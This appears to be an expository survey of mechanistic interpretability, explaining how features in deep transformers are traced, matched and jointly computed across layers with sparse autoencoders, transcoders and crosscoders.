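# Tracing computation that spans many layers in deep transformers

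## How a transformer's layers work together, and what tracing them means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, 70 to 90 of them in several of the largest open models of 2026. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which computations a network performs in those layers. Tracing, one part of this work, means following a single computation from layer to layer to find out which intermediate results the model forms between prompt and answer, and which of them cause which.

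### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and each layer then adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then transforms what has collected at its own position. With $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, and leaving normalisation aside for the moment:

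$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l) + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l)\big)$$

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls this recursion into a sum, in which the final vector equals the embedding plus the updates from every attention and MLP block. The unembedding matrix then maps the final vector to logits. Because this map is linear, each block's update adds its own contribution to each logit.

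Because the stream is a sum, layers that are far apart can also communicate directly. What a block in layer 3 adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so a block in layer 40 can read it. For this reason Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They define "virtual weights" between any two layers as the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later layer reads. These weights give how strongly the later layer picks up the earlier one's output.

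The residual stream has limited capacity, though. Each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their outputs.

### Attention, MLPs and normalisation

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable things. Its QK (query-key) part sets where the head looks: it compares the current position with every earlier one and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. Its OV (output-value) part sets what the head copies from those positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly adapted, a head's output at position $i$ is

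$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad a_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the head's own, much smaller dimension. Elhage and colleagues get a good deal out of a simple trick with this formula. Run the model once and record the weights $a_{ij}$, then run it again with those weights held fixed. The head's output is now a linear function of the stream, and linear functions are easy to take apart. The price is that a frozen pattern gives no account of why the head looked where it did.

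The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron, with one direction it reads from and one it writes to. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues, who had to leave MLPs out of their own analysis.

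Modern models also normalise the stream before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. The division complicates tracing because how strongly a block receives any one component depends on the size of everything else in the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual remedy of treating the divisor as a constant. If the attention patterns are also fixed, the MLPs are the only nonlinear part left.

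### Features, superposition and dictionaries

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a city. Most tracing methods treat each feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation vector as roughly a sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. This is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, such as features that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces.

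A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons often don't correspond to single features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting their directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Suppose the network stores one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. A readout that clips negative values to zero recovers the first feature perfectly unless both are present together, which hardly ever happens if each is rare. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition therefore works only if few features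 are active at a time, and the tools for undoing it also rely on this.

Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Its best-known symptom, neurons that respond to unrelated things, can also occur in networks that have enough neurons for all their features, so it is not enough to confirm superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary of features for one layer's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by $z$. In the standard version, training minimises

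$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes feature strengths towards zero. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of dictionary features active per token, and interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Good scores on the usual tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

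An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but tracing requires knowing how one state leads to the next. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is also sparse, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output. Each of its features has an encoder vector, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. Once the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the direct link between two transcoder features at the same position is the earlier feature's strength times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, rescaled by the divisor. Much recent work produces attribution graphs, which map single computations and consist largely of these links.

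### What tracing means

Tracing a computation means identifying the intermediate features between input and output and establishing the causal links between them. Elhage and colleagues found the smallest well-understood case, a two-step computation, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

Suppose token B follows token A early in a text, and A has just occurred again. A head in the first layer has already written, at B's position, that the previous token was A. A head in the second layer, at the new A, attends to the position with that mark and copies B into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head. They tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The intermediate feature is "the previous token was A",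 and the causal link runs through the QK part of the later head.

This case also shows why tracing has to separate direct effects from indirect ones. A component's direct effect on the output is what its update contributes through the residual stream without passing through any other block. Its indirect effect passes through later blocks that read the update. The first-layer head wrote its mark at B's position, but the model predicts the next token from the vector at the new A, so the mark's direct effect on that prediction is zero. The mark affects the prediction by changing where the induction head attends, so an analysis that freezes attention patterns misses nearly all of its influence.

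Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit, and its output causes a later MLP to subtract 2. The direct effect is 3, the indirect effect is −2 and the total effect is 1.

Researchers measure such effects by ablation or by attribution, and the two methods give different results. In an ablation, the researcher reruns the model with a component's output replaced by zeros, by its average over other prompts, or by its value on a different prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in the output. In the example, ablating the head lowers the logit by 1. An attribution divides the output of the original run among components, using the additive sum or gradients. An attribution that counts only the direct path gives the head a score of 3. Both numbers are correct, but the 3 does not predict how much the logit would change without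 the head.

Ablations are slow because each component needs its own run of the model. Ferrando and colleagues describe a gradient-based method, edge attribution patching, that scores every link between components with two forward passes and one backward pass. It is a linear approximation and sometimes misses links that matter. Ablations can also mislead, because replacing a component's output with zeros can put the model in states that don't occur in normal use, and later components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Using attribution to propose links and interventions to test them is a sensible approach.

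### Why depth makes tracing hard

A route from the embedding to the logits either passes through each block or bypasses it along the residual stream. A model with $L$ layers has $2L$ blocks and so $2^{2L}$ routes, which is about $7 \times 10^{10}$ for 18 layers and $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ for 100. Splitting blocks into heads, features and token positions makes the count larger.

Most of these routes contribute almost nothing. The classic evidence comes from image classifiers that share the transformer's additive design. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) examines a 110-layer network with 54 blocks and therefore $2^{54}$ routes. It measures the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, along sampled routes and finds that it shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route. Most of the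 total gradient came from routes 10 to 34 layers deep (5 to 17 blocks), although by the binomial distribution fewer than one route in 200 is that short.

A training signal in an image network is only indirect evidence about how a language model answers one prompt. Elhage and colleagues tested the same idea in a two-layer transformer. With attention patterns held fixed, they removed every term in which one head's output passed through a second head on its way to the logits, and the loss hardly changed. They expected such terms to matter more in larger models. Separate experiments are needed to find how many steps a large language model takes in sequence.

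Routes are also hard to separate in a model with MLPs. In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, each route is a separate term in a sum. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to everything in the residual stream at once, so its output doesn't split into a separate part for each contribution to its input. Transcoders are attractive partly because their active features are linear in their input, which restores the sum, at least approximately.

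Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of language-model designs, lists published depths for recent models, as does its update log, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026). The route counts in the table are calculated from those depths.

| Model | Developer | Layers each token passes through | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 70 | $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ |
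| Trillion-parameter model of October 2026 | Mistral | 72 | $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 78 | $9.1 \times 10^{46}$ |
| Step-5 Preview | StepFun | 92 | $2.5 \times 10^{55}$ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 93 | $9.8 \times 10^{55}$ |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | 106 (78 distinct) | $6.6 \times 10^{63}$ |

GLM-5.4 gets past 100 layers by running its layers 27 to 54 twice. The second pass uses the same layers on a different input, so a trace has to treat it as further steps. Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish their depths, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is known to have 96 layers. The open models of 2026 have no more distinct layers than that. Much of the added complexity is inside the layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces the textbook transformer's single MLP with 896 expert networks and a router that picks 16 of them for each token. Some designs also change the residual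 stream. Tencent's Hy4 carries four residual streams in parallel, so the single running sum described above fits it only loosely.

Nobody can search $10^{55}$ routes one by one, so tracing depends on methods that pick out the few that matter. Depth makes this harder. A feature can persist through many layers, and if each layer has its own dictionary, the feature appears again in each one. Several layers can also compute one feature together, so no single layer's dictionary shows the whole computation. When routes are redundant, removing a real cause may change very little. Dictionaries rebuild activations imperfectly, and errors from early layers feed into later ones. Attention moves information between positions, but methods that freeze attention patterns don't explain why it moves. Dictionaries that span layers also need more compute as models get deeper.

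## How a feature lasts, changes direction and disappears across layers

A feature that persists through several layers has a different number in each layer's dictionary. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found the panic feature of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, under number 21,891 in layer 0, number 19,235 in layer 1 and number 20,272 in layer 2. The numbers are arbitrary, and nothing in the dictionaries connects them. Tracing a computation that involves panic therefore requires matching the feature across layers, which in turn requires a definition of "the same feature".

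### What layers do to a feature

Suppose a layer writes a feature with strength $z$ along a unit vector $d$. The stream is then $x = z\,d + r$, where $r$ is everything else, and a later block that looks for the feature measures

$$d \cdot x = z + d \cdot r$$

before normalisation rescales the result. If no block writes along $d$ again, the residual connection carries $z$ unchanged to the last layer. A block can also strengthen the feature by adding more along $d$. When several layers in a row do this, their dictionaries contain an amplification chain, which a cross-layer transcoder can collapse into one feature. Or a block can read the feature along $d$ and write it along a different direction.

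A feature can disappear because a block cancels it. An MLP neuron does this if it reads along the feature's direction $d$ and writes along $-d$. If the feature has strength $z$ and the neuron writes $-0.9\,z\,d$, a tenth of the feature is left. Other blocks can also obscure the feature by adding content whose directions overlap with $d$. The sum still contains $z$, but $d \cdot r$ becomes so large that it no longer shows whether the feature is present.

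Normalisation can weaken a feature that no block has changed, if the rest of the stream grows. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small and found that the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.74 over roughly the last four layers, so a feature that stayed the same size would end at 57% of its earlier normalised strength. Of dilution, overwriting and cancellation, only cancellation removes information. A later block can amplify a diluted feature, and a good enough decoder can sometimes separate an overwritten one from its surroundings.

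Feature directions can also change together, as part of a rotation of the whole stream. Oskin fitted one rotation to the token vectors of successive layers, without using any concept directions, and the same rotation carried the concept directions from layer to layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that in two models, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream explains most of what a layer writes, and a pure rotation accounts for most of that. The exception is the first layer, which stretches and skews the stream three to five times as much as any later layer. A feature can therefore change direction at every layer without any block acting on it specifically. Rotation doesn't explain every change, though. In Oskin's models, the final answer arrives mostly as new content, and the best rotation captures only 38% of the change over the layers that write it.

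### Direction and activation as criteria of sameness

The cheapest way to match features uses direction. Scale the decoder vectors of two layers' dictionaries to unit length, then match feature $i$ of layer $A$ with the feature of layer $B$ that has the highest cosine similarity:

$$m(i) = \arg\max_k \; d_i^{A} \cdot d_k^{B}$$

Two features count as the same if they point in almost the same direction, which can be checked without running any text through the model. But there is always a most similar feature, even if the similarity is low, so the method needs a cutoff below which a feature counts as unmatched.

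The alternative is to run text through the model and compare the tokens on which features are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

$$\rho(i,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_i h_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on a token and the averages run over tokens. It equals 1 if the two strengths are proportional on every token, and 0 if the features are never active together. Balcells and colleagues use four relatives of this measure. Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting each feature's mean. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier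 one is active when the later one is.

The two criteria can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues construct pairs of features with a cosine similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, and pairs with the reverse, in dictionaries that rebuild the activations exactly. Their proof covers two dictionaries for the same point in a model. Across layers, the criteria have even more room to differ, because the model itself can change a feature's direction.

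For example, suppose a three-dimensional residual stream carries only one feature, for city names. Layer 1 writes the feature along (1, 0, 0), and layer 2 adds half as much in the same direction. In layer 3, an MLP neuron reads along (1, 0, 0) and writes along (−1, 0.6, 0.8). This cancels the feature along the old direction and leaves it along a new one, (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
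|---|---|---|---|
| Stream at "Paris" | (4, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 3.6, 4.8) |
| Stream at "Lyon" | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 1.8, 2.4) |
| Stream at "bread" | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Decoder vector | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Strengths on the three tokens | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 3, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |

The cosine similarity between the feature's directions is 1 for layers 1 and 2 and 0 for layers 2 and 3. Judged by direction, the feature disappears after layer 2 and a new one appears in layer 3. The activation similarity between layers 2 and 3 is $(36 + 9)/\sqrt{45 \cdot 45} = 1$, so judged by activation, it is the same feature in all three layers. Direction matching could also produce a false match, which is a worse error. If layer 3's dictionary contained an unrelated feature along (0.8, 0.6, 0), the method would link the city feature to it, because their cosine similarity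 is fairly high, at 0.8.

Which criterion is better depends on the purpose. The change of direction matters for working out circuits, because a layer 4 head that reads along (1, 0, 0) receives nothing after layer 3, but it doesn't matter for listing what the model represents. Ablating the feature after layer 2 also removes the layer 3 feature, because the neuron in layer 3 then has nothing to read. This shows that the first feature causes the second, but not that they mean the same thing, since a feature for Estonia can depend on a feature for the Baltic region.

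Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. If everything after the dictionary is linear, causal similarity equals the activation similarity times the cosine between the two feature directions after the later steps transform them. In that case, causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity, but two perpendicular directions can have identical effects.

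### What matching finds in language models

Nearest-direction matching can assign several features of one layer to the same feature of the next. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead look for the best one-to-one assignment. Their method, SAE Match, chooses the permutation $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between partners. For the decoder vectors this is

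$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\| \theta_i^{A} d_i^{A} - \theta_{\pi(i)}^{B} d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \big\|^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the feature's activation threshold, the strength it must exceed to count as active. Thresholds grow with the norm of the stream, so multiplying by them (called folding) puts the two layers on a realistic scale. Under this definition, a feature's counterpart is its partner in the assignment with the smallest total mismatch. Every feature is assigned a counterpart, even if it has no real one.

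Balagansky and colleagues applied SAE Match to Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer. They then had a language model compare the written descriptions of matched features. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same description. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to uneven sparsity in the early dictionaries, and choosing dictionaries with similar L0 did improve the fit. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because L0 varies between 59 and 141 in layers 0 to 4 and is nearly constant from layer 5, well before the matches improve.

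Another test skipped a layer by taking the features active before it, replacing each with its partner in the next dictionary, and decoding the result. From layer 10 onwards, the model's loss rose only a little. However, a control that passed on the previous layer's reconstruction, with no matching, worked about as well in later layers and better in early ones. The small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence for the matches, since it mostly reflects how little a single layer changes the residual stream.

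Features appear less stable when they are matched by their activations. Balcells and colleagues recorded 24,576 features per layer of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its Pearson correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. The panic feature passes this test from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of all features had no counterpart in the adjacent layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. Some apparently new features are combinations of old ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia is active almost only when two layer 1 features are active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia.

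Features that keep their direction across layers tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares automatically generated descriptions of matched features and finds an average similarity of 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions, against 0.157 for pairs with dissimilar ones. Most of the persistent features respond to a single token, typically a proper name such as "Cruz" or "Matt", so the result may not extend to abstract features. Persistence also varies with the kind of model. In models trained on single-cell biology data, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matches features by direction and finds that only 2 to 3% have a counterpart in the adjacent layer. In these models, the features that last longest have the least biological content.

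Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the features that vanish have really left the stream. If the next layer's dictionary merely lacked an entry for them, they would appear in its reconstruction error. So the researchers selected features that were active in one layer and had no good match in the next, and projected the next layer's error onto each feature's decoder vector from the earlier layer. If the dictionary had missed a feature, the projection would grow with the feature's strength, but they found no sign that it did. This is reasonable evidence that the features were erased along their original directions. It doesn't show which block was responsible, or whether a feature was cancelled or moved elsewhere, as the layer 3 neuron does in the example above. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the vanished features may have split or merged.

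### Feature-flow graphs and steering

Matching successive layers of the residual stream shows that a feature is new but not where it came from. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, therefore compare each feature with three dictionaries: one for the stream entering the layer ($R$), one for the attention output ($A$) and one for the MLP output ($M$). For a feature with direction $f$, the score for each location $P$ is the highest cosine similarity available there:

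$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

A high $s^{(R)}$ with low scores elsewhere means the layer passed the feature on. If $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is also high, the layer probably processed an existing feature. If only $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is high, the layer probably created the feature. When all three are low, the method doesn't explain where the feature came from. Linking the best matches through successive layers gives a flow graph, which traces a feature back towards the first layer.

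In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues compared these scores with which of the matched predecessors were active on the same token, and the two agreed fairly well. However, the largest group consisted of features with no active predecessor. Up to about layer 5, most origins are unclear. After layer 18, the MLPs introduce fewer new features and more features pass through. Balcells and colleagues, by contrast, found the most turnover in late layers. The two studies used different models and also counted features differently. Balcells and colleagues count every dictionary feature once and require matched features to have nearly proportional activation strengths over all tokens. Laptev and colleagues count a feature each time it is active and require only that its nearest predecessor be active too, which gives common features more weight and makes matches easier to find.

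To test whether the links are causal, Laptev and colleagues removed a predecessor from the stream or from a block's output and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the direction scores carry causal information. When a feature had predecessors in both the stream and the MLP output, all of them usually had to be removed to switch it off. Even then the feature often stayed on, so the graphs miss some causes.

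Flow graphs also proved useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding or removing features. Laptev and colleagues built flow graphs for ten features related to science, then suppressed the related features in many layers while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. A language model scored the continuations for topic and coherence. Suppressing features across layers worked better than suppressing the ten original features, and the results depended less on how strongly the features were suppressed. Promoting a topic in many layers made it more prominent but often made the text worse.

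The graphs themselves are harder to evaluate. Earlier work found that strongly activating a layer 12 feature for London made Gemma write about fashion and design. In the flow graph, the feature's early ancestors concern fashion, which may explain the effect. But a graph depends heavily on its cutoffs. In the particle physics graph, the layer 7 feature has a similarity of only 0.30 to its predecessor in the residual stream and 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and measurements. Laptev and colleagues classify it as processed. With the cutoff of 0.5 that they use when promoting topics, the chain would end at this feature.

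### One dictionary for every layer

When all layers share a single dictionary, features don't need to be matched between layers, because each feature has the same index everywhere. The idea goes back to Yun, Chen and colleagues, who fitted one sparse dictionary to the residual stream at several layers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). According to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), they were the first to show that shallow layers hold low-level features and deeper ones high-level patterns. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues rebuilt the idea with a sparse autoencoder. They treat the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so the same encoder and decoder handle every layer, and a feature is defined by the same direction throughout.

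They trained these dictionaries mainly on the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, and allowed 32 active features per token at each layer. Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To check, they converted each feature's strengths on a token into a distribution over layers,

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

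where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the strength of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. A feature that is equally strong in layers 3, 4 and 5 has a variance of 2/3, and one that is active only in layer 4 has a variance of 0.

Over 10 million tokens, a single feature was active across a wide range of layers. The variance in the layer where it was active averaged 54 to 88% of the total for all features together, and this share generally rose with model size. For a single token, though, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's overall variance. A typical feature is therefore active in one layer on one token and in a different layer on another, and seldom stays active across layers. Part of this pattern could come from the method, because a persistent feature drops out of the code as soon as 32 others at that layer are stronger. Lawson and colleagues attribute the pattern to drift in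 the representation, perhaps together with the growing size of each layer's changes.

If drift is the cause, correcting for it should help. They repeated the experiment with the tuned lens, which uses a trained linear map plus a constant at each layer to translate the stream into the last layer's coordinates. Activity on single tokens became more spread out, but the spread over all tokens fell to between 37 and 41%. The correction made less difference than they had expected.

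The shared dictionary also loses information. In the Pythia models, it left about 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained, and replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.40 to 0.57. In Gemma 2 2B, it left 21% unexplained and the loss rose by 1.48, which is a large increase. Crosscoders give each feature a separate direction at every layer instead of one fixed direction, but Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that the activation of a typical crosscoder feature depends on only about two layers.

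### Splitting, training runs and rotation

A feature may have one entry in one layer's dictionary and several in the next, such as a general "evidence" feature followed by separate features for legal and scientific evidence. This is called feature splitting, and neither activation similarity nor direction matching handles it well. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the parts keep the original direction and divide the tokens among themselves. The activation similarity between the whole and a part is then the square root of the part's share of the squared strength. With four equal shares, each part scores 0.5, and a part with a 90% share scores 0.949, which would narrowly miss a cutoff of 0.95. Direction matching gives every part a cosine of 1 with the whole, so it doesn't reveal the split. A one-to-one assignment can pair the whole with only one part, which leaves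 the others with unrelated partners. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match.

Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow fractional matches. Each feature's weight is its share of the total squared strength, and their method distributes one dictionary's weights over the other's with the least total mismatch. In the example of four equal parts, a quarter of the general feature's weight goes to each part. They developed the method for separately trained dictionaries at one point in a model, but the same reasoning applies between layers if the comparison uses activations.

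Suvorikova and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs trained in the same way on the same activations learn partly different features when their random starting points differ. So when a feature seems to appear or disappear between layers, the change must sometimes be an accident of training. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer would show how often this happens, since any mismatch between them cannot come from the model's computation.

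Rotation is the most tractable of the three problems. Separately trained copies of one model are an extreme case, because their coordinate systems are unrelated. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine such copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and finds that an SAE from one copy fails completely on another until a single fitted rotation aligns them. The rotation restores most of the reconstruction, but agreement on which features are active rises only from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44. Within one model, one could similarly rotate layer $A$'s decoder vectors into layer $B$'s coordinates before comparing them, but this would correct only the part of the change that all features share. In the worked example, the other features might not have moved at all, in which case no single rotation would reconnect the city feature.

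*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) proposes a more flexible map from an earlier layer's stream $v_l$ to a later one,

$$\hat{v}_{l+k} = T_r\, v_l + b$$

where the matrix $T_r$ has a limited rank $r$, so that it can use only a few directions of the earlier stream. The test is whether the predicted vector gives the right strength along the decoder vector of a later SAE feature. If it does, the later feature was already linearly present $k$ layers earlier, whatever direction it had then. This map would recognise the city feature in the example. It could also link a feature to something merely correlated with it, so the method includes an intervention that writes the predicted strength back into the stream and checks whether the associated behaviour returns.

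## Features that several layers compute together

Several layers can each write part of a feature, so that no single layer's output contains all of it. Matching features between layers works less well in this case than when one layer writes a feature and later layers pass it on. To find jointly written features, researchers have to distinguish them from features that later layers only strengthen and from the steps of a longer computation.

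### Successive layers as almost parallel branches

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explain why a model might split a feature in this way. Leave attention aside, and write $u_{10}$ and $u_{11}$ for the MLPs of layers 10 and 11 and $x$ for the stream that enters layer 10. After both layers, the stream is

$$x + u_{10}(x) + u_{11}\big(x + u_{10}(x)\big)$$

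If layer 11 did not depend on layer 10's output, the last term would be $u_{11}(x)$, and the two MLPs would act like a single MLP with twice as many neurons. The two layers are therefore parallel branches except for one extra edge, the handoff, which carries layer 10's output to layer 11.

A single step of a computation can use neurons in more than one layer. Lindsey and colleagues think this may happen naturally when a model has more layers than its computation has steps. If a 90-layer model needs ten steps to answer a question, each step has nine layers available on average, and there is no obvious reason for a step to be confined to one of them.

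Superposition spreads features over many neurons within a layer. In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that jointly compute a feature belong to several layers. For example, suppose a neuron in layer 10 writes 2 along a direction $d$ for the word "party" in legal texts, and also for "flour" in recipes. A neuron in layer 11 writes 2 along $d$ for the legal "party", and also for "goal" in football reports. After both layers, the residual stream has 4 along $d$ for the legal "party" and 2 for "flour" and "goal". A later neuron that subtracts 2 and clips negative values to zero is active only for the legal "party", which neither layer isolates on its own. A transcoder trained on layer 10 alone would capture the writes along $d$ in contracts and recipes, but not layer 11's role in separating them.

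### Joint computation, amplification and multi-step circuits

Two layers can write on the same token without computing a feature together. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each write a vector of length 2 at the word "party" in a contract, and the residual stream then contains a feature for the legal sense along the unit vector $d$.

In joint computation, the stream entering layer 10 already encodes that the word is "party" and that the text is legal. Both layers read these two properties, and each writes half of the feature. In amplification, layer 10 detects the legal sense by itself, and layer 11 reads the result along $d$ and adds the same amount again. In a multi-step circuit, layer 11 depends on an intermediate result from layer 10. For example, layer 10 might detect that the text is legal and write this along another direction $m$, and layer 11 might combine it with the word to produce the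 feature along $d$.

Cutting the handoff helps to separate these cases. The researcher recomputes layer 11 as if layer 10 had written nothing, but keeps layer 10's own write in the final sum. The feature's strength then changes from

$$d \cdot u_{10}(x) + d \cdot u_{11}\big(x + u_{10}(x)\big) \quad\text{to}\quad d \cdot u_{10}(x) + d \cdot u_{11}(x)$$

| | Joint computation | Amplification | Multi-step circuit |
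|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 writes | 2 along $d$ | 2 along $d$ | 2 along $m$ |
| Layer 11 writes | 2 along $d$ | 2 along $d$ | 2 along $d$ |
| Strength along $d$ after both | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 11's write after the cut | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength along $d$ after the cut | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength if layer 10 is ablated entirely | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between the two writes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cut leaves the jointly computed feature at full strength, halves the strength of the amplified one, and removes the multi-step one. An ordinary ablation of layer 10 doesn't distinguish amplification from a multi-step circuit, because it also removes the part of the feature that layer 10 itself wrote.

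The cut is harder to interpret when amplification is strong. If layer 11 adds $g$ times what it reads along $d$, then $1/(1+g)$ of the feature remains after the cut. This is half when $g = 1$ but only 5% when $g = 19$, which looks much like a multi-step circuit. So the researcher also checks whether the two layers write in the same direction or, over many tokens, in the same subspace. They do for a strongly amplified feature, but not for an intermediate result along $m$.

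A real feature can be partly joint computation and partly a multi-step circuit. If layer 11 computed half of its write from $x$ and took the other half from the handoff, the strength after the cut would be 3. Layer 11's attention block can also pass on layer 10's output, so the cut has to cover that path, and the normalisation divisor should stay at its original value. Like any ablation, removing a whole MLP output can put layer 11 in unusual states. Replacing the output with its average instead of zeros reduces this problem. A backup route that becomes active only after the cut could also make a multi-step circuit look like joint computation.

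Nobody seems to have published a handoff cut for the features of a multi-layer dictionary. The evidence on cross-layer superposition comes mostly from the dictionaries themselves.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for several layers at once. Each feature has one strength per token, but its direction can differ from layer to layer. In the basic version from Lindsey and colleagues, the activations $h_l$ of all covered layers together determine the feature strengths $z$, and these strengths rebuild every layer:

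$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E_l\, h_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_l = D_l\, z + c_l$$

Here $E_l$ and $D_l$ contain the encoder and decoder vectors for layer $l$, and $b$ and $c_l$ are learned constants. A crosscoder therefore matches features across layers during training, by activation rather than direction.

A crosscoder trained on MLP outputs could describe the legal sense of "party" with one feature that has equal decoder vectors at layers 10 and 11, whether the two layers compute the feature jointly or layer 11 amplifies it. For a multi-step circuit that computes "legal text" first and then the legal sense of "party", it would normally use two features, because "legal text" is active on many more tokens. But if an intermediate result and a final one nearly always occur together, the crosscoder can merge them into one feature whose direction changes between layers.

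Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_l \|h_l - \hat{h}_l\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \|d_i^{\,l}\|_2$$

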